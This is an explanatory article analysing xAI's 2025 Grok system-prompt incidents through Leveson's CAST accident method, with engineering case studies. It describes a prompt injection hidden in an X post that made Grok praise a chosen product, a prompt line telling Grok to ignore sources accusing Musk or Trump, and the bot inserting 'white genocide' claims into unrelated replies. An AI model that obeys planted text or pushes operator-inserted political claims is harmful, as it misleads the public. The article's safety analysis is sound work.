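# The Grok prompt incidents of 2025 as failures to control change

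## The Grok reply bot, its system prompt, and safety as a control problem

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk started in 2023. The name also covers the large language models behind the chatbot: programs that have learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, one word or fragment of a word at a time. People use Grok on its own website, in phone apps and on X, the social network that used to be Twitter, which xAI owned by the summer of 2025. (By May 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, was counting Grok among its own products, in a stock-market filing quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a weblog on language models.)

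Grok also has its own account on X, @grok, a reply bot that publicly answers under other people's posts when a user tags it. In May and again in July 2025, the bot posted things that xAI had to disown. Both times, the company blamed the instructions the model received rather than the model itself.

Unlike most chatbots, which answer one person in private, the reply bot usually posts its answers in conversations that other people are already having. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 requests and replies from the bot's first twelve weeks, beginning on 7 March 2025, and found that 79.8 per cent of the requests came from inside an existing thread. More than half asked for information or a fact-check. These threads are often political. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected over a million posts from threads in which the bot took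 part between March and early October 2025. The biggest topics included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety, and users regularly asked the bot to decide who was right.

Any one reply usually has a small audience. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the replies it followed up after 48 hours had 20 views or fewer, while the posts at the top of the threads had a median of 39,304. But a shocking reply can travel much further because readers copy it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes from screenshots of July replies that had already disappeared from X.

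### How one reply comes about

Suppose a user sees a photograph of a flooded airport on X and writes underneath, "@grok is this real?" The tag triggers ordinary software, which must collect everything the language model will need before it runs, because the model retains nothing from its last reply. The assembled context is everything the model receives for one reply, including xAI's standing instructions, any text that code adds, the posts in the thread and any search results.

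Since May 2025 xAI has published the prompts for its chat assistant and for the reply bot on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版*, a page on a Chinese developer site, reproduces the files as they stood on 16 May. The reply bot's file is a short template with two gaps. Its opening lines identify the model as Grok, replying to a query on X, and ask for balance and neutrality. Code fills the first gap with the user's question and the second with an analysis of the post, prepared in an earlier step. Ten instructions follow. Several concern the form of the reply, which should use the language of the question, stay within 750 characters, and leave out formatting marks. Others concern the model's attitude. It should be "extremely skeptical", should not defer blindly to mainstream media, and should treat the analysis as a first-pass internet search and not as its own beliefs.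 The last instruction is "Just output the final response."

This template is good evidence of how the code builds a context, but weaker evidence of exactly which lines were live on a given day. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and in July 2025 Willison pointed out that lines the company was blaming for the bot's behaviour had never appeared there.

The search results are the part of the context that xAI controls least. According to X's help page for Grok, the system decides for each question whether to search public posts and the web, so the context can include text written by strangers. In February 2025 a user, Fabian Stelzer, posted a hidden instruction on X next to a nonsense word, "FriedGangliaPartyTrap". When somebody then used that word in a question to Grok, the search found the post, and Grok answered with a haiku praising a product that Stelzer had chosen.

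Once the context is complete, the model produces a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is finished. Code then posts the reply under the @grok name.

No person reads the bot's replies before it posts them. Mei and colleagues counted 14,213 replies in the median hour between mid-August and mid-November 2025, or about four a second, and the bot answered only about 62 per cent of the posts that tagged it. Traffic may have been lighter at the time of the two incidents, because xAI opened the feature to all users only in early August, but approving replies by hand would have been impractical even at a tenth of that rate. xAI's statement of July 2025, reproduced at length on the Dutch web page *groks instructies*, describes tests before a release and monitoring by technical staff afterwards, but does not mention approval of individual replies.

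### What one sentence can do

The system prompt is the part of the context that stays the same from reply to reply. It contains the operator's instructions, which come before the conversation, although the reply bot's published template also puts some after the user's words. Developers train models to give these instructions precedence. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a ranking with the system prompt at the top, the user's message below it, and text returned by tools such as web search at the bottom. Models learn this ranking with varying success, and text from the bottom can still override the instructions above it, as Stelzer's haiku shows.

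A smaller bot of the same design might have the system prompt "You answer questions on a social network. Be brief and accurate." One user asks it whether a photograph is real, another asks for a cricket score, and a third wants a joke about cats. If an employee adds "Always mention the weather in Lisbon" to the prompt, all three replies will include Lisbon's weather, although none of the users asked about it and the model hasn't changed. Every reply changes at once because the code copies the new sentence into every context it assembles.

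A vaguer instruction would be harder to judge. "Be cheerful" is harmless in a reply to a wedding photograph but harmful in a reply to a funeral notice, and an employee who tested it only on a few wedding photographs would not see the problem.

Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". However, Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still only predicting the next word. A sentence in the prompt changes which replies are likely, sometimes by a lot, but it does not work like a line of program code, which a computer executes the same way each time, so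 the operator finds out what the sentence does by trying it.

### Editing a prompt and retraining a model

Training a chatbot's model further is a slower way to change its behaviour than editing its prompt. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine which continuations are likely. Grok-1, the 2023 version, has 314 billion of them. A training run takes examples, time and a great deal of computing, and it produces a new model to test. A prompt edit needs no training run, and Neumann and colleagues write that prompts "can be modified instantly through text edits". New wording for the reply bot takes effect as soon as the code starts to use it, which can happen within minutes.

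xAI has used this speed for repairs. Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and repeated an offensive meme about itself. Willison recorded the remedy on 15 July: a new passage in the prompt to the effect that, on questions about the model's own identity, outside sources "cannot be trusted". The same week shows how restless a prompt can be. Neumann and colleagues list changes to one Grok prompt on 9, 12 and 15 July. xAI deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims, added a reworded version of it three days later, and three days after that took out a line about dry humour and put in one that asked for independent analysis.

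Reversing an edit is as quick as making one, since the operator only has to restore the old text, and the next reply will follow it. Replies already posted stay on X until somebody removes them, and screenshots of them can remain even after that.

A training run is slow and expensive enough that many people will know about it before its results reach the public. But one person can change every reply with a one-line edit to the prompt, and nobody else may notice unless the company requires a second person to review it. Code also decides which text goes into the context, so a software update can change the instructions for every reply even if nobody edits the prompt file.

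### Safety as control

No component breaks in any of these cases. The added sentence is good English, the code copies it faithfully, and the model continues the text it receives, yet the reply may still be a disaster. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that software seldom breaks as a valve does. It normally causes harm by doing what its developers intended in a setting where that behaviour is unsafe. Her accident model, STAMP, therefore treats safety as a problem of control, and investigators using CAST, the method that builds on it, look for controls that were missing or ineffective.

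The basic unit of the model is a loop, and driving is an example. The driver is the controller, and the moving car is the controlled process. Pressing the accelerator or the brake is a control action, a command the controller uses to change the process. The speedometer supplies feedback, from which the driver forms a belief about the car's speed. The driver acts on this belief, which Leveson calls the process model, rather than on the speed itself. A computer also has a process model, in the form of stored values.

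Suppose the owner now fits larger tyres. The speedometer counts turns of the wheel, and each turn covers more road than before. It used to be exact, but now it shows 110 kilometres an hour when the car is doing 118. The brakes, engine, speedometer and driver all work as they did before, but the process model is wrong, so the driver breaks the speed limit without knowing it.

A hazard is a state of the system from which a loss can follow if conditions turn out badly. A car going too fast to stop within the distance its driver can see is in a hazardous state, even if the road is clear. A safety constraint is a rule that the system's behaviour must follow to avoid a loss. In this example, the car must always be able to stop within the distance its driver can see. Leveson's own example is a chemical reactor in which the pressure must never exceed a particular value. She defines risk by how well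 the controls can enforce such constraints, whereas older methods multiply the probability of a failure by its severity.

For the reply bot, the controllers are the people at xAI who write its prompt and release its code. Their control actions are edits, updates and, as a last resort, switching the bot off. The controlled process is the stream of public replies. Feedback comes from staff who monitor the replies and X users who complain about them. The process model is what the controllers currently believe about the bot, especially which instructions are live and how the bot behaves under them. A hazard exists as soon as the live instructions can make the bot answer an ordinary request with a hateful or false reply, even if nobody has made that request yet. One resulting constraint is that no text should be applied to every reply until somebody has checked how it affects them.

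Feedback comes later for the bot than for a driver, who can read the speedometer before anything goes wrong. Nobody reads the bot's replies in advance, so feedback from the live bot comes from replies the public can already see. Only tests before release can give an earlier warning, so the moment of change matters most. Leveson writes that accidents usually follow a change of some kind, and that companies too often skip their own procedures for handling one.

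xAI attributed both of the reply bot's bad episodes to changes to its instructions. In May 2025 the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unsupported claim, in answers to questions about baseball and other unrelated topics. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, in a statement included in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. In July 2025 the bot posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a code update that had added old instructions to the model's input, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

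## How CAST investigates a loss that follows a change

xAI's two explanations describe events: somebody edited a prompt without permission, and a code update added old instructions. Both could be true and still leave open why one edit could reach every public reply, or why nothing stopped the update before users saw its effects. CAST is a method for working on the open part.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) sets out the method in nine steps. Joel Parker Henderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)* condenses her later handbook into five parts. Investigators assemble basic information, model the control structure, analyse each component's role in the loss, look for flaws in the structure as a whole, and write an improvement programme. They need not finish one part before starting the next, and often go back for more facts.

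### The five parts, applied to a hospital algorithm

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) applies all five parts of CAST to a hospital case. The case is number 124 in the AI Incident Database, a public index of harms and near-harms from AI systems. Walsh and Schulker are data scientists at CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

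To assemble basic information, investigators first define the system's boundary and identify the loss, the hazard that led to it and the safety constraint that should have prevented the hazard. Here the loss was death or injury, the hazard was that high-risk patients were not enrolled in a care programme intended for them, and the constraint was that the system must enrol them. Investigators then list the events in order, without drawing conclusions or assigning blame.

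The programme gave extra care to patients with complex needs, but hospitals could afford only a limited number of places. Developers trained a machine-learning model on old insurance claims to predict each patient's cost, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. Hospitals automatically enrolled patients whose risk scores from the model were above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. Other Black patients had probably been left out despite being as sick as white patients who got a place.

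*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from older disasters, discusses the same algorithm. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model gave them lower scores. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that spending, their stand-in for need, was biased.

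Modelling the control structure means drawing who directs whom and what information comes back. In Walsh and Schulker's diagram, the patients are at the bottom. The algorithm enrols or releases them, and refers less clear cases to doctors, who make the same decision. Higher up, administrators approve or refuse the algorithm, and engineers train it. Clinical data flows up from the patients, but the administrators and engineers get no information about how well the algorithm's choices turn out.

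The analysis of each component covers its responsibility, its part in the loss and the reasons for its behaviour. This is what Walsh and Schulker recorded:

| Component | Responsibility | Part in the loss | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted a poor stand-in for need | Could not see how the model worked; had no feedback on its effects |
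| Engineers | Build a model that helps to do so | Chose the stand-in | Knew little of the medical and social setting; had no better measure and no feedback |
| Algorithm | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Passed over some of them | Predicted future claims, not future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not make up for the algorithm's omissions | Trusted the algorithm, which assigned patients automatically; had similar biases |

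The column for reasons is the hardest to fill. Once investigators know the outcome, they can easily write down what people should have done, but that does not explain why those people did something else. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* recommend assuming that "nobody comes to work to do a bad job" and asking why each action made sense at the time.

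The lecture's example is Comair flight 5191, which crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Its pilots believed they were on runway 22 but took off from runway 26, which was too short. Construction work had changed the route to runway 22, and their chart showed the old route. The airport had faxed Comair a notice of the change, but Comair's internal procedures did not get it to the crew. The lack of runway lights did not alarm the pilots because they had the impression that lights were out all over the airport. The air traffic controller, who was doing two people's jobs on too little sleep, also believed the aircraft was at runway 22 and cleared it for take-off. The pilots' and the controller's process models were both wrong, and the pilots' was out of date because they expected the old route to runway 22.

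The controller's clearance was an unsafe control action. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists four kinds. (STPA is the companion method to CAST; engineers use it to look for hazards before a loss.) A controller can fail to give a command that is needed, as when someone in charge of a prompt leaves a harmful line in place. A controller can give a command that itself creates the hazard, such as adding a harmful line. The command can come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, as when they remove a harmful line hours late. It can also last too long or stop too soon, as when a temporary instruction stays in the prompt after it has served its purpose.

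Whether a control action is unsafe depends on the context. "Cleared for take-off" is an ordinary command that became dangerous because the aircraft was in the wrong place. Similarly, the instruction "Be cheerful" causes problems when the model is replying to a funeral notice.

In the fourth part, investigators look for flaws that do not belong to any one component. Henderson's list of these includes communication, safety culture, economics and changes over time. In the hospital case, Walsh and Schulker found that the algorithm had a great deal of authority over decisions. It could instead have given doctors recommendations or checked their decisions afterwards, but this would help only if the doctors did not share its bias. Feedback was missing throughout, although simply counting the enrolled patients' chronic conditions might have provided it. Administrators and doctors knew things that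 could have improved the design, but they did not know how the model calculated its scores.

The improvement programme follows from these flaws. Walsh and Schulker recommend bringing medical experts and a more diverse panel into the design and review of the algorithm, training it to predict something closer to health than cost is, publishing its decisions without patients' names, and trying other ways to divide work between the algorithm and doctors. In Henderson's summary, the programme also needs people responsible for each measure, a schedule, a budget and a later check on whether the measure worked. Walsh and Schulker do not include these, and as outsiders they could hardly assign work inside a hospital.

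Outsiders also have trouble filling in the reasons column. Leveson analysed a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, from the official report. She could only surmise some of the reasons for management's decisions, because the report lacked answers to questions that investigators working from a control view would have asked the designers.

Walsh and Schulker also looked for patterns in 100 incidents from the same database and found 7 kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard. The most common losses were loss of life or injury and damage to property, mainly from AI systems that move and had failed to keep a minimum distance from something. Loss of freedom or income came mainly from systems that help make social, judicial and workplace decisions, through wrongly imposed sanctions or withheld benefits. The losses and hazards were not specific to AI, though the unsafe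 control actions might be. The team selected incidents with tangible harm or a near miss, so the sample would mostly exclude hateful posts by a chatbot.

### The case against one root cause

Leveson objects to naming a root cause and stopping there, as an investigator might do with the engineers' choice of cost in the hospital's failure. Her longest example in *Engineering a Safer World* is Bhopal, India, where in December 1984 a Union Carbide plant released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, which killed thousands of people. Shortly before, workers had washed out some pipes without inserting a slip disk, a plate that keeps water from flowing where it should not.

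The worker responsible for the disk had not come in. The plant had stopped covering for absent staff because demand had fallen and the company wanted to reduce its losses. Management had also cut the maintenance and operating crews by half. The refrigeration unit, the water spouts, the flare tower and the scrubber for escaping gas were out of operation. A similar leak had occurred the year before, and nobody had dealt with its causes. Leveson concludes that if somebody had inserted the disk that day, something else would have triggered an accident. The earlier leak makes her conclusion plausible, though nobody can prove it.

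She also objects to calculating risk as if connected events were independent. Cost-cutting lay behind many of the events that led to the Bhopal disaster. If engineers ignore that link and multiply the probabilities of the broken scrubber, the broken flare tower and the missing disk, the result is so small that the disaster looks like extraordinary bad luck. An investigator who names one event as the cause can miss the same link.

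The MIT lecture calls the habit of settling on a single cause "root cause seduction". Finding one cause gives an organisation a feeling of control, so it fixes the symptom but not the process that produced it, and the same accident happens again in another form.

Henderson grants that identifying one straightforward cause makes it easier to work out a response, and an operator with a harmful line in a live prompt should remove it before studying the company's culture. But the investigation should continue after the repair. Leveson argues that naming either sabotage or error as the root cause ignores most of the chances to prevent a similar accident. People who knowingly break a rule are still responsible for doing so, but the lecture leaves blame to the courts. A safety investigation should examine why there was no safeguard besides the rule.

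### Planned and unplanned change

Leveson remarked in 2026 that accidents usually follow some change. This proves little by itself, because a system that changes every day will have changed shortly before any accident. Her individual cases are better evidence because they show which check people left out.

Workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor for repair and replaced it with a temporary pipe without a proper hazard analysis, and the plant exploded. An earlier modification of the process had caused the crack. Organisational changes can have similar effects. Before the water contamination at Walkerton, Canada, the government had privatised its testing laboratory without considering how the environment ministry would learn of bad results.

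Leveson concludes from such cases that an organisation must evaluate how a planned change affects safety before making it. Management of change is the set of procedures for doing this, covering proposal, review, testing, release and reversal. These procedures take time, but less if the original designers wrote down their assumptions, because reviewers then need to repeat only the part of the safety analysis that the change affects. Most industries have such procedures, but Leveson infers from the number of accidents after unexamined changes that companies often do not enforce them, a complaint she repeats in 2026. She wants organisations to reward people who put safety ahead of other goals, and to hold people accountable for skipping the procedure even if no accident follows, because most skipped checks do no visible harm and staff soon come to think that skipping them is safe.

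Formal exceptions can have the same effect. At the time of the *Columbia* accident in 2003, NASA was regularly waiving its requirements for more than 3,000 potentially critical ways the Space Shuttle could fail, and over a third of these waivers had gone ten years without review. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, waived its rules only once in more than 45 years, in 1967, for USS *Scorpion*, which sank with its crew within a year. The cause of that sinking is still disputed, so the comparison is not conclusive.

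Unplanned changes are harder to control because nobody proposes them. People adapt their work to save effort, and each adaptation may be sensible. In 1994 American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Controllers in the radar aircraft responsible for the area had gradually stopped handing helicopters over to one another as they entered the no-fly zone. They had also stopped using a set of code names for destinations that the helicopter pilots still used, and nobody noticed that the two sides no longer understood each other.

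Tests had once shown that the catalyst pellets in Shell's reactor at Moerdijk did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that operators used to warm the reactor. The composition of the pellets changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. Everyone still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible, so during a restart the operators took the alarms and pressure swings for normal behaviour, and the reactor exploded. Leveson suggests turning such assumptions into warning signs. If safety depends on using the pellets that were tested, somebody should regularly check that the plant still uses them.

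To handle unplanned change, Leveson wants organisations to write down what must stay true, make somebody responsible for each item, and use audits and other feedback to catch departures before a loss. She includes "unauthorized changes in procedures" among the things to watch for. An unauthorised prompt edit counts as unplanned change, even though the person who makes it has planned it. Review can't catch an edit that its author never submits, so the operator has to either block edits that lack a second person's approval or detect them quickly.

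### The loss of the Milstar satellite

In 1999 a Titan rocket launched a Milstar military communications satellite. The rocket's upper stage, Centaur, lost control of its roll and left the satellite in a useless orbit. Centaur's software processed its data correctly, but one number in the data was wrong. An appendix of Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* examines how the error passed every check.

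The constant was one of five in a filter, a small calculation that kept Centaur from reacting to the sloshing of the satellite's fuel. The satellite's manufacturer had asked for the filter but later found it unnecessary. Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, kept it for "consistency".

In December 1997 the company's control designers sent the correct values to its software group on paper, along with the location of an electronic copy. More than a year later, an engineer in the software group was combining over 700 constants from many sources into one database for the flight. The electronic copy was gone, so he started from another file in which he had to change only the five filter values, and typed them in by hand. He entered one of them as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 because he typed its exponent as zero instead of one.

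His supervisor did not check the typed values. A control designer compared a printout with the original list, but the two showed the numbers in different formats, and he missed the error and signed. He did not know that someone had typed the values by hand or that nobody would run them in a simulation before launch. Quality assurance staff then confirmed only that the form had all its signatures. They had rated the constants as low risk because this area had caused no trouble on earlier flights.

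Several teams tested the flight software, but none ran it with the value used in flight. Lockheed Martin's laboratory ran its simulation with the correct design values. Analex, an outside company, was responsible for independent checks. Its Cleveland office verified that the filter's design was correct, and its Denver office ran the software with default values. Denver also compared the flight constants with another table, but that table contained the same error, so the two matched.

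Lockheed Martin's laboratory could have loaded the real values. Its engineers no longer knew this because companies had merged and people had left. Analex's Denver staff believed that their simulation would not exercise the filter enough for the real values to matter. After the loss, both groups learned that a run with the real values would have exposed the error.

Each team did its own job correctly, and each thought that another had tested the finished data. The accident board could not find anyone responsible for the whole process. The Air Force office in charge of the launch was moving from close to looser supervision, and had lost more than half of its outside support for monitoring software since 1994. It considered the software "mature, stable" and assigned its people to hardware. Leveson also concludes that the programme probably had no system safety effort, because the accident report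 does not mention one. This is the weakest part of her analysis, since reports leave things out.

Blaming the engineer would have left all of this unchanged when the next typing error occurred. A more useful result is the safety constraint that testers must run the software as it will fly, with the constants it will use. The same issue arises with a system prompt, which is also data that a program loads. A test that uses a different prompt or context from the live one can pass even when the live instructions are wrong.

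### Can the method handle learned behaviour?

A checker could look up the correct value of the filter constant, but a chatbot's reply has no such value, so it is not obvious that STAMP, the accident model behind CAST, carries over to AI. Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP but consider it an open question whether its tools must change for systems that are "often specified inductively rather than procedurally". An analyst can compare the written steps of an ordinary program with the safety constraints. A trained model has learned from examples, and nobody has written down what it will do with a new sentence in its prompt. An analyst who draws the trained model as one box in a control structure may therefore be unable to tell which sentences are dangerous.

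*RL-STPA* (2026), a study of systems that learn by trial and error, starts from the premise that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for a trained neural network. STPA also takes a lot of labour and expert knowledge, and researchers have found it too slow for rapid development, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a proposal for safety engineering in software built on machine learning. This slowness matters for a prompt, which an operator may change several times in a week.

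Many hazards arise outside the model. Mylius grants that the inner workings of an advanced model are a separate research field, but applies STPA to the surrounding system of people and software that handles filtering, monitoring and release. In the hospital analysis, for example, Walsh and Schulker did not need to look inside the algorithm, because the harm came from what engineers had chosen to predict and from feedback that nobody collected. Every control structure in this section also includes people, who, like the model, have no specification.

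Kroll and colleagues add that surprising behaviour is not new in software. Large internet companies use a discipline called site reliability engineering to keep complicated, constantly changing services running. Its practitioners agree limits with management in advance and delay new features when a service exceeds them. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the discipline accepts some failure and works only as long as managers honour the agreement.

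The reply holds up well for how staff propose, test, release and reverse a change. An analyst can insist that staff test a new prompt on ordinary questions, and in the complete context the live bot will receive, without knowing how the model turns that context into words. The reply is much weaker on how many questions are enough or which wording will cause trouble, where only experiments on the model can help. Kroll and colleagues also warn that the more detailed a STAMP analysis is, the more readily people may take passing it as proof that the system is safe.

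## February and May 2025: two prompt edits blamed on employees

A CAST analysis starts by listing events in order. For xAI's prompts, they begin in February 2025, three months before the "white genocide" replies. The company had just released Grok 3, then its most advanced model. One user of the chat assistant asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and share its instructions for answering. Euronews (2025) reported that Grok called Musk "a notable contender" and disclosed an instruction to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

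On 23 February a user posted the wording on X: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." The post, which Latin Times (2025) reproduced, places the line in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. That position may explain how the answer could still name Musk. The line told the model to disregard search results that accused him of spreading misinformation, but it did not forbid criticism of him, and the model could still use other results and what it had learned in training.

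Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, confirmed the edit on X. He wrote that "an employee pushed the change because they thought it would help" (The Decoder, 2025) and that xAI reversed it once users complained. In a reply that Willison quotes, he added that the employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported his claims that the employee had come from OpenAI and that Musk had no part in the edit. He also said the newcomer "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*).

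Babuschkin also defended the company's openness, writing that xAI deliberately let users see its system prompts so that they would know what it was asking of Grok. The openness helped in this case, since users read the line, objected to it, and got it removed. Euronews later found that Grok now answered the question about disinformation with Musk's name.

The repair may not have lasted. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions April tests in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that the company was steering the model by other means, such as further training. Different search results could also have changed the answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody called for openness about these other means too.

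The February line affected answers that people received in private. The @grok reply bot started about two weeks later, so the next unauthorised edit affected public replies.

### 14 May by the clock

"White genocide" means the claim that white farmers in South Africa are victims of a racially motivated campaign of murder. South African courts have rejected it, and experts attribute attacks on farms mostly to robbery and the country's high crime rate. The claim was in the news that week. On Monday, 12 May, a first group of white South Africans landed in the United States as refugees under a Trump administration programme. On Tuesday Musk shared a video of a road lined with white crosses, adding, "So many crosses." The person who posted the video claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout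 White Genocide Conspiracy*, users asked @grok whether this was true, and the bot replied that the crosses honour farmers of all races.

xAI dated the edit to "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on Wednesday, 14 May. California was on daylight time, so the label should have been PDT. Gizmodo took the company to mean the time on Californian clocks, which is 6:15 AM in New York, and The New York Times' *Employee's Change Caused xAI's Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (2025) likewise has "just after 6 a.m. Eastern". All the times that follow are Eastern.

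Many of the replies began normally. When one user asked how many times the streaming service HBO Max had changed its name, the bot answered that it had done so twice, then turned to "white genocide" in South Africa, saying that "some claim" it is real. It made a similar digression when another user asked about the earnings of the baseball pitcher Max Scherzer. When users objected, the bot apologized for going off topic, then returned to South Africa in the same reply, according to *The Grok 'White Genocide' Incident Shows How AI Can Become a Propaganda* (Molloy, 2025).

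The edit did not affect every reply. When a Gizmodo reporter wrote "@grok is this true?" under a comedy writer's old post with a photograph of his puppy, Grok replied with a paragraph on farm murders. But it gave a sensible answer to the same question under a well-known joke about spending $3,600 on candles, and it also responded normally to a question about a magazine article. Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About 'White Genocide'* suggests that many people had asked about the candles before, which might explain the sensible answer.

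The replies were also less one-sided than some of the coverage implied. The New York Times wrote that the bot would "falsely insist" that a genocide was taking place, but the reply under a picture of a puppy called the claim "highly contested", gave the police's lower figures alongside a campaign group's higher ones, and ended by calling the truth unclear. This still misled readers, because courts had dismissed the claim and the reply presented it as an open question.

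Gizmodo credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, with noticing the replies first. He posted about them on X at 1:29 PM, a little over seven hours after the edit. That time comes from the number in the address of his post, which Hip-Hop Wired links to and which encodes the time of posting in milliseconds since November 2010. It is not clear what the bot was posting in the meantime. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* puts the replies in the early hours of 14 May, while The New York Times reports that users noticed them in the afternoon. Either people overlooked the first replies for hours, or the change took some time to show.

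Other reporters confirmed the pattern soon after Toler posted, and the business channel CNBC reproduced it with its own questions. Toler later wrote that X had "fixed it", according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025). Platformer reported that the talk of genocide stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted. By 6:45 PM Gizmodo's puppy reply was also gone, and only a screenshot remained. If the bot had stopped by then, the edit was in effect for between seven and twelve and a half hours. xAI's statement doesn't give the time of the repair, so outsiders can't narrow this down.

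The company also did not answer reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer. It posted its statement on X at 9:08 PM on Thursday, 15 May, nearly 39 hours after the edit. It was already 16 May in Europe, so some accounts give the later date.

### What xAI disclosed

xAI's account of the event itself takes up three sentences. Someone had made an unauthorised modification to the prompt of the "Grok response bot" on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated the company's internal policies and core values. The company had conducted a thorough investigation and was taking steps to make Grok more transparent and reliable.

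Later in its statement, xAI conceded that the edit had "circumvented" its existing code review for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, to add checks to ensure that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review", and to set up a team to watch round the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed. How much these measures could control depends on how the edit got past review, which the company did not explain further.

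xAI also did not name a culprit. It wrote that a modification "was made" and mentioned employees only in its promise about review. The New York Times and the Associated Press, whose report Newsday (2025) carried, both wrote that an employee had made the change. This is a natural reading, because an outsider could hardly have circumvented an internal review, but it goes beyond the company's words. CNN went further in Reilly's *A 'Rogue Employee' Was Behind Grok's Unprompted 'White Genocide' Mentions*, which attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to the company. xAI's statement does not contain the phrase. It appears in a joking reply that the bot posted afterwards, which VentureBeat quotes next to the official text.

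The statement does not give the text of the edit, the reason for it or the number of affected replies, and it does not mention South Africa. Engadget noted that xAI also did not disclose what had happened to the person responsible. In February, by contrast, the public had seen the offending line and Babuschkin had offered a motive. The prompts published from 15 May onwards do not supply the missing details, because the files begin after the edit.

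TechCrunch's *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that May was the second time xAI had publicly acknowledged that an unauthorised change was behind controversial replies. Babuschkin said that an employee changed the prompt in February without asking anyone, whereas xAI said that someone bypassed an existing review process in May. xAI may have introduced the review between the two edits, or the February employee may have skipped it too.

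### Where the text entered the context

Before xAI gave an explanation, outsiders guessed that somebody had edited the prompt. One of them was Matthew Guzdial, who researches AI at the University of Alberta. He thought the company could be adding text about South Africa in front of users' messages. Molloy quotes him from an interview with the technology site 404 Media, along with Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who said that if this was true, xAI had released the change "without sufficient testing".

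Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* reports a different explanation from Colin Fraser, a data scientist who worked on trust and safety at Meta. Fraser supposed that a separate model, which users never interact with, first searches the web and X and writes a "Post Analysis", which code then adds to the context of the model that writes the reply. He thought someone had given the instruction about South Africa to the first model, so its analyses kept raising the subject and the second model followed them. Anyone who asked Grok for its system prompt would then find nothing unusual.

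Fraser's evidence was that several of the bot's replies referred to a Post Analysis. The template that xAI published shortly afterwards supports him, since it has a slot for an analysis from an earlier step. One of the affected replies also fits his account. When a user asked "Are we fucked?", the bot's answer brought in the genocide, "which I'm instructed to accept as real based on provided facts", according to the screenshot in Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer*. "Provided facts" sounds more like a briefing than a standing rule. The February line had also appeared next to the search results.

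xAI's statement seems to contradict Fraser, because it places the edit in the response bot's prompt. But each step that uses a language model needs a prompt, and the company did not specify which one it meant. The normal replies about candles and the magazine article do not decide the matter either. A separate analysis for each post could leave some posts untouched, but a model can also apply a single system prompt unevenly. If Fraser was right, the reply bot's published template would not have revealed the edit even if it had been public on 14 May, because the template shows only the gap for the analysis and not the instructions for writing it.

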